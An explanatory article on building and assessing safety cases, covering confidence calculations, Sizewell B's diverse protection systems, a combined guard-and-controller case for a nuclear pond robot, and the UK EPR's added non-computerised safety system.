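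The calculations above require an assessor to state doubt as a percentage. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that risk cannot be assessed properly otherwise. The robot example supports their argument, since a 10% doubt about the controller contributed far more to the expected collisions than the claimed pfd did. An assessor who ignored the doubt would have underestimated the average pfd by a factor of 34.

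It is harder to combine many such judgements across a large tree. Guiochet and colleagues' formula for alternative support turns confidences of 75% and 50% into 87.5%. This is the same as multiplying doubts of 25% and 50% to get 12.5%, so it overstates confidence if the legs share an assumption. Their formula for joint support gives each leg a weight. If both weights are 0.5, full confidence in one leg and none in the other still leaves 25% confidence in the claim. They intend this, because a lower weight means that the claim does not strictly need that leg. In a safety case where every part has to hold, the same weights would give 25% confidence in a claim that should have none.

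Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, favours probabilistic methods for assessing an argument whose steps fall short of proof, but acknowledges that no method is generally agreed. With Bloomfield he has since developed Assurance 2.0, a method of building and judging assurance cases (a term that covers safety cases and similar arguments about other properties). Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe its three perspectives. The case's author first builds a sound argument for the claim, and may attach probabilities to it. The next step is to search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining doubts. For the pond, a defeater might be that a current carries the robot further than it drifted in the tank.

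In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add a new way of calculating confidence that uses how an argument divides a claim into smaller ones. They describe the method as "simple, systematic and sound".

Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA, tried to reproduce the worked examples in several publications on methods for measuring confidence. Diemert and colleagues report that the pair had little success or got implausible results, and that they concluded the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

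Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods, and the obstacles they mentioned to using formal assessment methods included extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the field.

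For an argument with two legs, a small calculation is useful because it shows which assumption matters most and how much a shared assumption could lower confidence. A single confidence percentage for an argument tree with hundreds of nodes is much less trustworthy. An assessor would learn more about the pond robot by asking what could make both the proof and the tests wrong than by arguing over whether the final confidence is 94% or 96%.

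### Sizewell B

The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear power station used two protection systems, and its operator also used two argument legs for one of them. The primary system is computer-based, and the secondary system is simpler and hard-wired. Each has four channels, two of which must agree before the system acts.

A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The station would therefore depend on the software alone for the rarest faults.

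The software became a matter of public concern. A minister said, in an answer recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the nuclear installations inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate also published its requirements for the software.

According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, Nuclear Electric's case for the software used a two-leg argument, following a "special case" procedure in the inspectorate's principles. One leg relied on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system through testing and code analysis. Both depended on expert judgement. ONR's present division into production excellence and independent confidence-building follows the same pattern.

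The American company Westinghouse had supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed it extensively. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this work. Static analysis examines a program without running it, and this analysis was retrospective because the software already existed. Ward also cites Nuclear Electric's work to demonstrate that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code. An analysis of the source code would be worthless if the chips contained a different program.

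Littlewood and Rushby give 10⁻³ as the pfd that assessors required of the primary system. The secondary system made this modest figure useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs once in ten years and the station must limit the resulting accident to once in a million years. The protection then needs a pfd of 10⁻⁵. A primary system at 10⁻³ and a secondary at 10⁻² would together achieve this if they failed independently.

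Without the secondary system, the software would need a pfd of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times lower than ONR now considers justifiable. Showing a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, and showing 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, the primary system could meet the target alone, because a pfd of 10⁻³ would reduce accidents to one in 10 million years. The hard-wired system was therefore most useful for more common faults, where the software would otherwise have needed an implausibly low pfd.

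The two systems also called for different evidence. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* uses Sizewell as a model and contrasts an extensive primary system with a secondary system simple enough that a logical argument could show its design has no faults. Assessors of a complex program have to accept that it has design faults, and showing that these almost never matter would take more evidence than they could practically gather.

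Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that separate assessments found both systems reliable enough. The figures assessors assigned to common mode failure, rather than random component failure, limited what the operator could claim.

A few years later, an official study group looked back on such cases in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The group found that it had often been difficult and expensive to show, at licensing, that software was dependable enough. It advised that safety cases should require no more than the quite modest software reliability that engineers can demonstrate. It also urged those involved at Sizewell B to record their experience while memories were fresh.

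ONR has continued to examine both the devices and the evidence. For the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, it examined the reliability figures for each protection system and for the systems in combination. One of these systems is non-computerised. ONR also examined the scope of independent confidence-building for the main computer-based system, including statistical testing and static analysis.

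## Rebuilding the safety case when both measures are claimed

An operator that wanted to rely on both the guard and the verified controller would start with a separate argument for each, but none for the two together. Anderson and Dennis conclude that the guard loses some of the benefits of autonomy, which the controller might provide. The operator would have good reason to want both, since the robot could then steer round most obstacles and still stop if the steering failed.

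### The published tree

In outline, the collision branch of RAIN's tree looks like this:

- Claim: the collision hazard is mitigated and managed
  - Method 1: the guard adequately mitigates the hazard
    - The guard is adequate to prevent collision
      - The guard is simple
      - Its design and implementation are adequate
  - Method 2: the decision-making and avoidance system adequately mitigates the hazard
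    - Its design and implementation are adequate
  - Recovery: if protection fails, a planned recovery operation follows

The arguments for the two methods reach the same conclusion, that the method is adequate, so either one is enough to support the claim above them. The operator can delete the other without changing that claim, but has to keep the recovery argument with either method.

The layout doesn't show this difference, because all three arguments have the same link label, "Has support". Some links elsewhere in the tree are labelled "Has subclaim". *Claim C1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.1.1*, which concerns the guard, has one link of each kind, so the labels don't show whether a claim needs every branch beneath it.

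Other notations can make the choice explicit. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* provides argument patterns, which are reusable outlines with blanks for the details of a particular system. In one pattern, engineers can use evidence from the current level of design, a more detailed level, or both to show that software meets a safety requirement. The branch is labelled "At least 1 of 2". The same label above the pond robot's two methods would show that either is enough.

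Leaving both methods in the tree does not make a combined case. If the methods are alternatives, the tree contains two reasons to think one measure is enough, but no account of what the two measures achieve together. If every branch has to hold, a flaw in the argument for the controller would defeat the whole claim, even if the guard worked perfectly. Either way, the operator has not shown that the measures rarely fail together, that neither interferes with the other, or that staff can manage safely while one is under repair.

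### Counting the controller twice

The two arguments also treat the control system differently. In Method 1, RAIN claims only that the control system will place no more than two demands a year on the guard. In Method 2, Anderson again assumes two demands a year, but claims that the controller deals with all but three in 10,000 of them. The controller is part of the control system, so Method 2 takes credit for something that may already have helped keep demands in Method 1 down to two a year.

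Suppose the operator multiplies two demands a year by both pfds. If the two demands are what remains after the controller has steered away from everything else, the operator has counted the steering twice. The collision rate should be 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, from the guard's pfd alone. If the two demands arise before the controller acts, the number left for the guard is:

2 × (3 × 10⁻⁴) = 6 × 10⁻⁴ demands a year, or one in about 1,700 years

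A combined case must therefore state where it counts demands, and the simplest place is before either measure acts. The operator could check the figure by logging how often the robot heads for an obstacle, including the times the controller turned it away.

Several other published statements would become false or incomplete. The table includes some from *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, which covers the controller's diversity and independence, and from the summary in *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*.

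| Published statement | What changes when the operator claims both measures |
|---|---|
| The safety claim for this hazard rests on the guard | It rests on both measures and the parts they share |
| The robot has no diverse means of making decisions | The whiskers and relays provide a separate way of deciding to stop, but the robot still has only one way of deciding where to steer |
| Diverse or independent actuation is unnecessary, because removing power makes the motors safe | The guard's relays are a separate way of removing power, and the case depends on them |
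| The guard is independent of the control system except for its power supply | The two also share propellers, water conditions and possibly staff |
| Any further measure would be disproportionately expensive | This cannot apply to a second measure that the operator is fitting because it is reasonably practicable |

Some of the wording also needs correcting. *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1* concerns the controller but refers twice to "the guard", apparently because Anderson adapted the text from Method 1. In a combined case, a reader could mistake those sentences for evidence that the whiskers had been tested. Anderson also calls the guard "partially segregated" in the summary but simply segregated in RAIN's argument about its design.

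### A tree for the pair

The operator could rebuild the collision branch as follows. The pfds are illustrative, and each measure's target is at the better end of the range that ONR associates with Class 3 equipment.

- Claim: in this pond, within the stated operating limits, the guard and the controller together reduce the risk of collision to ALARP
  - The two measures have a sound common basis
    - The requirements for both are correct
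    - The operating limits suit both
    - The parts that both use leave the robot safe if they fail
    - The robot heads for an obstacle no more than twice a year before either measure acts
  - The controller fails on no more than one demand in 100
  - The guard fails on no more than one demand in 100
  - The measures are sufficiently independent
    - Functionally
    - Spatially
    - In their operating principles
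    - In the people who design and maintain them
  - Stopping takes priority over steering, and neither action makes the other dangerous
  - Together, the measures fail on no more than two demands in 10,000
  - Staff keep the risk under control when one measure is out of service
  - Staff can recover the robot safely after a stop or a collision
  - No other set of measures would be a reasonably practicable improvement
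    - One measure would not be enough
    - A third would be grossly disproportionate

Every branch of the safety argument now has to hold. An operator who deleted the guard would also have to rewrite the claims about independence, priority and combined reliability.

The top claim specifies the pond and the limits because the evidence may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates how to define such a claim with an insulin pump that is "adequately safe for routine use". Notes beside the claim specify which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and that "adequately safe" means the risk from every hazard is ALARP. The argument then takes the hazards one at a time. Similar notes for the robot would identify its hardware and software versions, the pond, and the highest dose a collision could give.

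### Shared requirements and limits

Both published methods include the same sentence about impact energy. In each, an analysis has supposedly shown that the energy of the worst impact, plus a margin that Anderson leaves blank, is too low to be unsafe. A combined case should make this claim only once, because a mistake in the value for safe energy would undermine both measures.

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 50-kilogram robot has 1 joule at 0.2 metres a second and 4 joules at 0.4. In a presentation, RAIN (2022) suggested that analysis might show that even the greatest possible impact could not damage the pond's structure. An operator should try this analysis first, because if it succeeded, the wall would need neither measure. The operator would still have to show that hitting the stored material was harmless.

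If the analysis failed, both measures would need the same speed limit, because the controller needs time to turn the robot and the guard needs the robot to stop soon after a whisker touches something. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) offers a way to record such dependencies. It divides a safety case into modules and gives each a contract, which lists what the module assumes about everything around it and what it guarantees if those assumptions are true.

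The guard's contract might assume that the robot never exceeds 0.2 metres a second and that all power to the propellers passes through the guard's relays. It would guarantee that touching a whisker cuts the power. The controller's contract might assume that the collision sensor can detect a wall from a metre away. If the operator fitted a different sensor, engineers would have to re-examine the controller's module and its links to other modules, but they could leave the guard's module alone if its assumptions still held.

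McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian company DNV, base their advice on industrial experience. They disagree with Hawkins about where to put the reasons for trusting evidence. Hawkins separates the risk argument, which covers only the direct causes of harm, from confidence arguments about matters such as staff competence. He thinks mixing them makes a case long and hides its main point. McGeorge and Glomsrud justify each step where it occurs and say this removes the need for a separate confidence argument.

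Either approach would work for most of the pond case. But when an operator claims two measures, the risk argument should include some facts about staff, such as whether the same engineer calculated the stopping distance for both.

### Independence claims

Anderson already compares the collision sensor with the image classifier, but both are part of the controller, so the operator needs a new comparison between the controller and the guard. The table uses ONR's four types of dependency, with invented examples of evidence.

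| Dependency | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | No single fault keeps a propeller running despite both measures | Engineers create short circuits in the assembled robot and check that the power still goes off |
| Spatial | No leak or knock disables both measures | Engineers flood each compartment in turn and repeat the stopping test |
| Inherent | The whiskers respond to obstacles that the collision sensor misses | Tank trials with thin poles, soft sludge and loose cables |
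| Human | No single person's mistake disables both measures | Separate teams calculate the stopping distance, and separate technicians check each measure after maintenance |

The existing evidence on power supplies is only partly relevant. The motors share a power source with the controller but have their own power conditioning, which protects the electronics from fluctuations caused by the motors. To claim both measures, the operator also has to show that a fault in the electronics cannot power a motor that the guard has switched off.

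### Priority between stopping and steering

Wiring can give the guard priority over the controller. If the guard's relays are in the propellers' power supply, it can stop the propellers whatever command the controller sends. The controller should have no connection through which it could delay or reset the guard.

The priority claim also has to cover what happens after the power is cut. Engineers have to show that a robot stopped halfway through a turn will not hit anything hard enough to do damage. When power returns, the controller should discard its old commands and take new sensor readings. A person should have to restore the power deliberately, because otherwise the robot could start again as soon as its whisker bounced off a wall.

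### Combined reliability

The guard faces only the demands that the controller has failed to handle, so the combined claim depends on the guard's pfd for those demands, not for all demands. The table compares Anderson's figures with the more modest targets in the new tree. The allowances for shared causes of failure are illustrative.

| | Anderson's figures | Targets in the new tree |
|---|---|---|
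| Controller's pfd | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Guard's pfd over all demands | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Allowance for shared causes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Pair's pfd | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Demands left for the guard each year | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| Guard's pfd when the controller has failed | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
| Collisions a year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the modest targets, the robot would collide about once in 2,500 years, less often than the once in 1,700 years that Anderson claims for the controller alone, even though each measure would need to be only as reliable as good Class 3 equipment. An operator who claims both measures can therefore set a much lower reliability target for each.

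The modest figures are also easier to test. About 150 trials without a failure would support a pfd of one in 50 with 95% confidence. Engineers could run the trials with obstacles that the controller misses and with deliberate faults in its sensor and software. This would test the two measures together without assuming that they fail independently, but only if the trials resembled the controller's real failures. The operator would have to keep testing the guard in service, because normal use will not reveal faults in a device that has to act once in 50 years.

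### Operating with one measure

Suppose each measure is out of service 5% of the time, never at the same time, and the operator keeps the robot running with the other. The average pfd is:

(0.90 × 0.0002) + (0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0012

This is six times the pair's target, and 85% of the expected collisions come from the 10% of the time when only one measure is working. If the operator limited running with only one measure to 1% of the time, the average would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The simplest rule would be to keep the robot out of the water until both measures work.

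If the operator allowed the robot to run without the controller, a person would have to steer it. That person might steer it towards obstacles more often or less often than twice a year, so the safety case would need a separate demand rate for manual steering.

In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR expects a case to identify every operating limit needed for safety, and asks inspectors to check that the operator can trace each one to the plant. Hawkins suggests marking such claims so that operating staff can find the parts of the argument that apply to them. At the pond, the rule about missing measures would go in the checklist staff complete before launching the robot.

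Recovery also needs a new plan. Anderson notes that the requirements for both methods should cover how to leave the safe state, but this is harder with the guard. If the robot comes to rest with a whisker pressed against a wall, the guard will keep the power off. Staff would have to pull the robot away with a line or override the guard. Overriding it would leave only one measure in place while the robot was touching an obstacle.

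### The timer as a cheaper option

Before adding the guard, an operator should consider the backup timer that Anderson suggests, which cuts propeller power if the software responds too slowly to a warning.

The sensor and the decision software each account for a third of the controller's claimed pfd, and the remaining third is unexplained. A good timer would remove most of the software's share, but it would remove none of the sensor's share without a claim for the classifier.

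| Protection | Approximate pfd | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller and timer | 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller and guard | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The timer's benefit might be smaller than this. The claim for the decision software already includes its runtime monitors, and the published design also contains watchdog timers, which normally detect software that has stopped responding. An operator should not take credit again for failures that these devices already catch.

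The timer also needs the right setting. Suppose the robot moves at 0.2 metres a second, detects a wall from a metre away and needs 0.2 metres to drift to a stop. The timer must cut the power within four seconds. If a normal turn takes three seconds, a setting of three and a half seconds would work. But if the sensor detected the wall only from 0.7 metres, the timer would have to act within two and a half seconds, before a normal turn had finished, and the robot would stop at obstacles it could have avoided.

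A timer requires fewer changes to the safety case. It would go beneath the controller as a backup for one of the controller's parts, and the operator would have to show that a software fault could not disable the timer. But the timer depends on the controller's sensors, so the operator would still be claiming one measure.

### Why not one measure, and why not three?

The published ALARP argument is near the top of the tree and covers the whole robot. ONR expects operators to state explicitly why risks are ALARP and to explain any departure from good practice. For a pair of measures, this explanation is clearest directly beneath the collision claim, where a reader can compare the pair with smaller and larger sets of measures.

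Suppose a collision could give a worker 20 mSv, a harm worth £2,000 at the earlier valuation. With a pfd of 10⁻² for the controller and a disproportion factor of three, the operator could justify spending up to £120 a year on the guard. If each collision also cost £10,000 in recovery work, the guard would save almost £200 a year. A simple guard might cost more than that, so the case for it would depend partly on doubts about the controller and on what ONR accepted as good practice.

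The operator would also have to include the harm the guard might cause. With the invented figures used earlier for false stops, testing and interrupted turns, the guard would prevent about 0.39 mSv a year and add 0.34 mSv. Remote restarting and a safe response to interrupted turns are therefore part of the ALARP argument as well as good design.

An operator could instead consider using only the guard. This would be cheaper to justify, but the robot would stop at every obstacle its ordinary navigation missed. If the operator wants steering software for the survey anyway, most of its cost is a survey cost, and only the extra cost of proving it to a safety standard counts as a cost of the second measure.

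A third measure would be worth much less. With the pair's pfd at 2 × 10⁻⁴, the ceiling on spending for another measure would be £2.40 a year, even for a dose of 20 mSv. Half of the remaining failures would come from causes that the guard and the controller share. A third device with the same power supply might not prevent those, so the operator would do better to improve the supply.

### Looking for ways the argument could fail

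An operator who has already decided to fit both measures may look only for evidence that supports this decision. Hawkins calls this confirmation bias and considers it a common weakness of safety cases. He cites Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which described the aircraft's safety case as "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Hawkins proposes a six-stage method. Engineers draft one level of the argument about risk, look for challenges to it, decide how to answer them, and act on those decisions before drafting the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the operator updates it as the system or its use changes. Hawkins treats the argument as a proposal that later stages may change, rather than assuming that its claims are true when they are written.

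At the pond, an engineer might ask whether a cable could wrap round the robot without pressing a whisker. If so, the inherent-independence claim would be too broad, and the operator would have to add a sensor or clear the cables first. Another engineer might ask whether a water current could push the robot into a wall after it has stopped. That risk would need a limit on the current, because neither a better switch nor a better proof would reduce it. It helps to raise such challenges early, because moving a relay on a drawing is much easier than moving it on a finished robot.

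### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA had to rebuild a combined case on a far larger scale for the UK EPR. Two computer platforms would have provided much of the reactor's protection. Teleperm XS ran the main Protection System. SPPA-T2000 ran systems for everyday control and the Safety Automation System, which backed up the Protection System for some faults.

In April 2009 British regulators raised a formal issue about this arrangement. According to ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), one company had originally developed both platforms, and the design was overly complex. Less important systems could send signals to the Protection System, although British practice normally allows signals to travel only the other way. The assessor judged that this significantly compromised the Protection System's independence.

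French and Finnish regulators had similar concerns about their versions of the design, and in November the three countries' regulators issued the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). *Focus on EPR's systems* (World Nuclear News, 2009) quotes their finding of "a high degree of complex interconnectivity between the control and safety systems". Energy Daily quotes their objection that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, "they should not fail together".

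EDF and AREVA claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the common processing parts of the Protection System and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000. ONR, the British assessor, thought these figures would be very difficult, if not impossible, to justify. But the companies found they could not simply substitute more believable figures, because the plant's estimated risk would then approach or exceed ONR's Basic Safety Levels.

They therefore added a third system, the Non-Computerised Safety System, to protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* identifies its technology as a platform called UNICORN. With this backup, the companies could reduce the claims for the computers:

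| Platform or system | Original pfd | Revised pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| Product, if all act and fail independently | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The products are equal because the companies relaxed the two computer claims by a combined factor of 1,000 and claimed the same factor for the new system. The product is only illustrative, since the systems do not all respond to every fault and are not perfectly independent, but it shows how adding a third system can make the individual claims more believable without increasing the total claim.

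The companies also agreed to make communication from the Protection System one-way, to justify any exceptions individually, and to provide displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. The regulator closed the formal issue in November 2010, as World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reported. ONR still required more work on independence, reliability and the parts that several systems shared.

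ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) reports that the companies then compared the two computer platforms and found common hardware and software. The companies proposed replacing some firmware in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000, and excluding another chip from SPPA-T2000.

The systems also shared equipment outside the platforms. One set prepared sensor signals for the Protection System, the Safety Automation System and the non-computerised system, so a fault there could have affected all three. Another determined which system's command had priority at each pump or valve. The companies proposed diverse modules for both jobs. The pond robot's equivalents are its power supply and the relays that give stopping priority over steering.

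EDF and AREVA also had to improve their argument for independence. In their first document, they explained what a demonstration would need but did not provide one, so ONR asked for more and received a comprehensive rewrite. To compare designs, the companies set graded levels of diversity. For example, the lowest level of human diversity required different designers, and the next required separate management teams with no direct communication. ONR found that the companies had not numbered these levels the same way in all their documents.

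Each system still needed its own evidence. The companies planned 50,000 tests of the Protection System, 48,000 of them statistical. When they analysed its hardware, they found that a few of its functions missed their reliability targets, and they agreed to change the design or test the equipment more often.

In March 2013 ONR accepted that the companies could claim the combined reliability of the three systems. The companies had not yet completed the detailed design and had no definitive reliability data for the non-computerised system's final modules, so ONR required the future operator to finish demonstrating diversity, independence and reliability before the safety equipment arrived on site.
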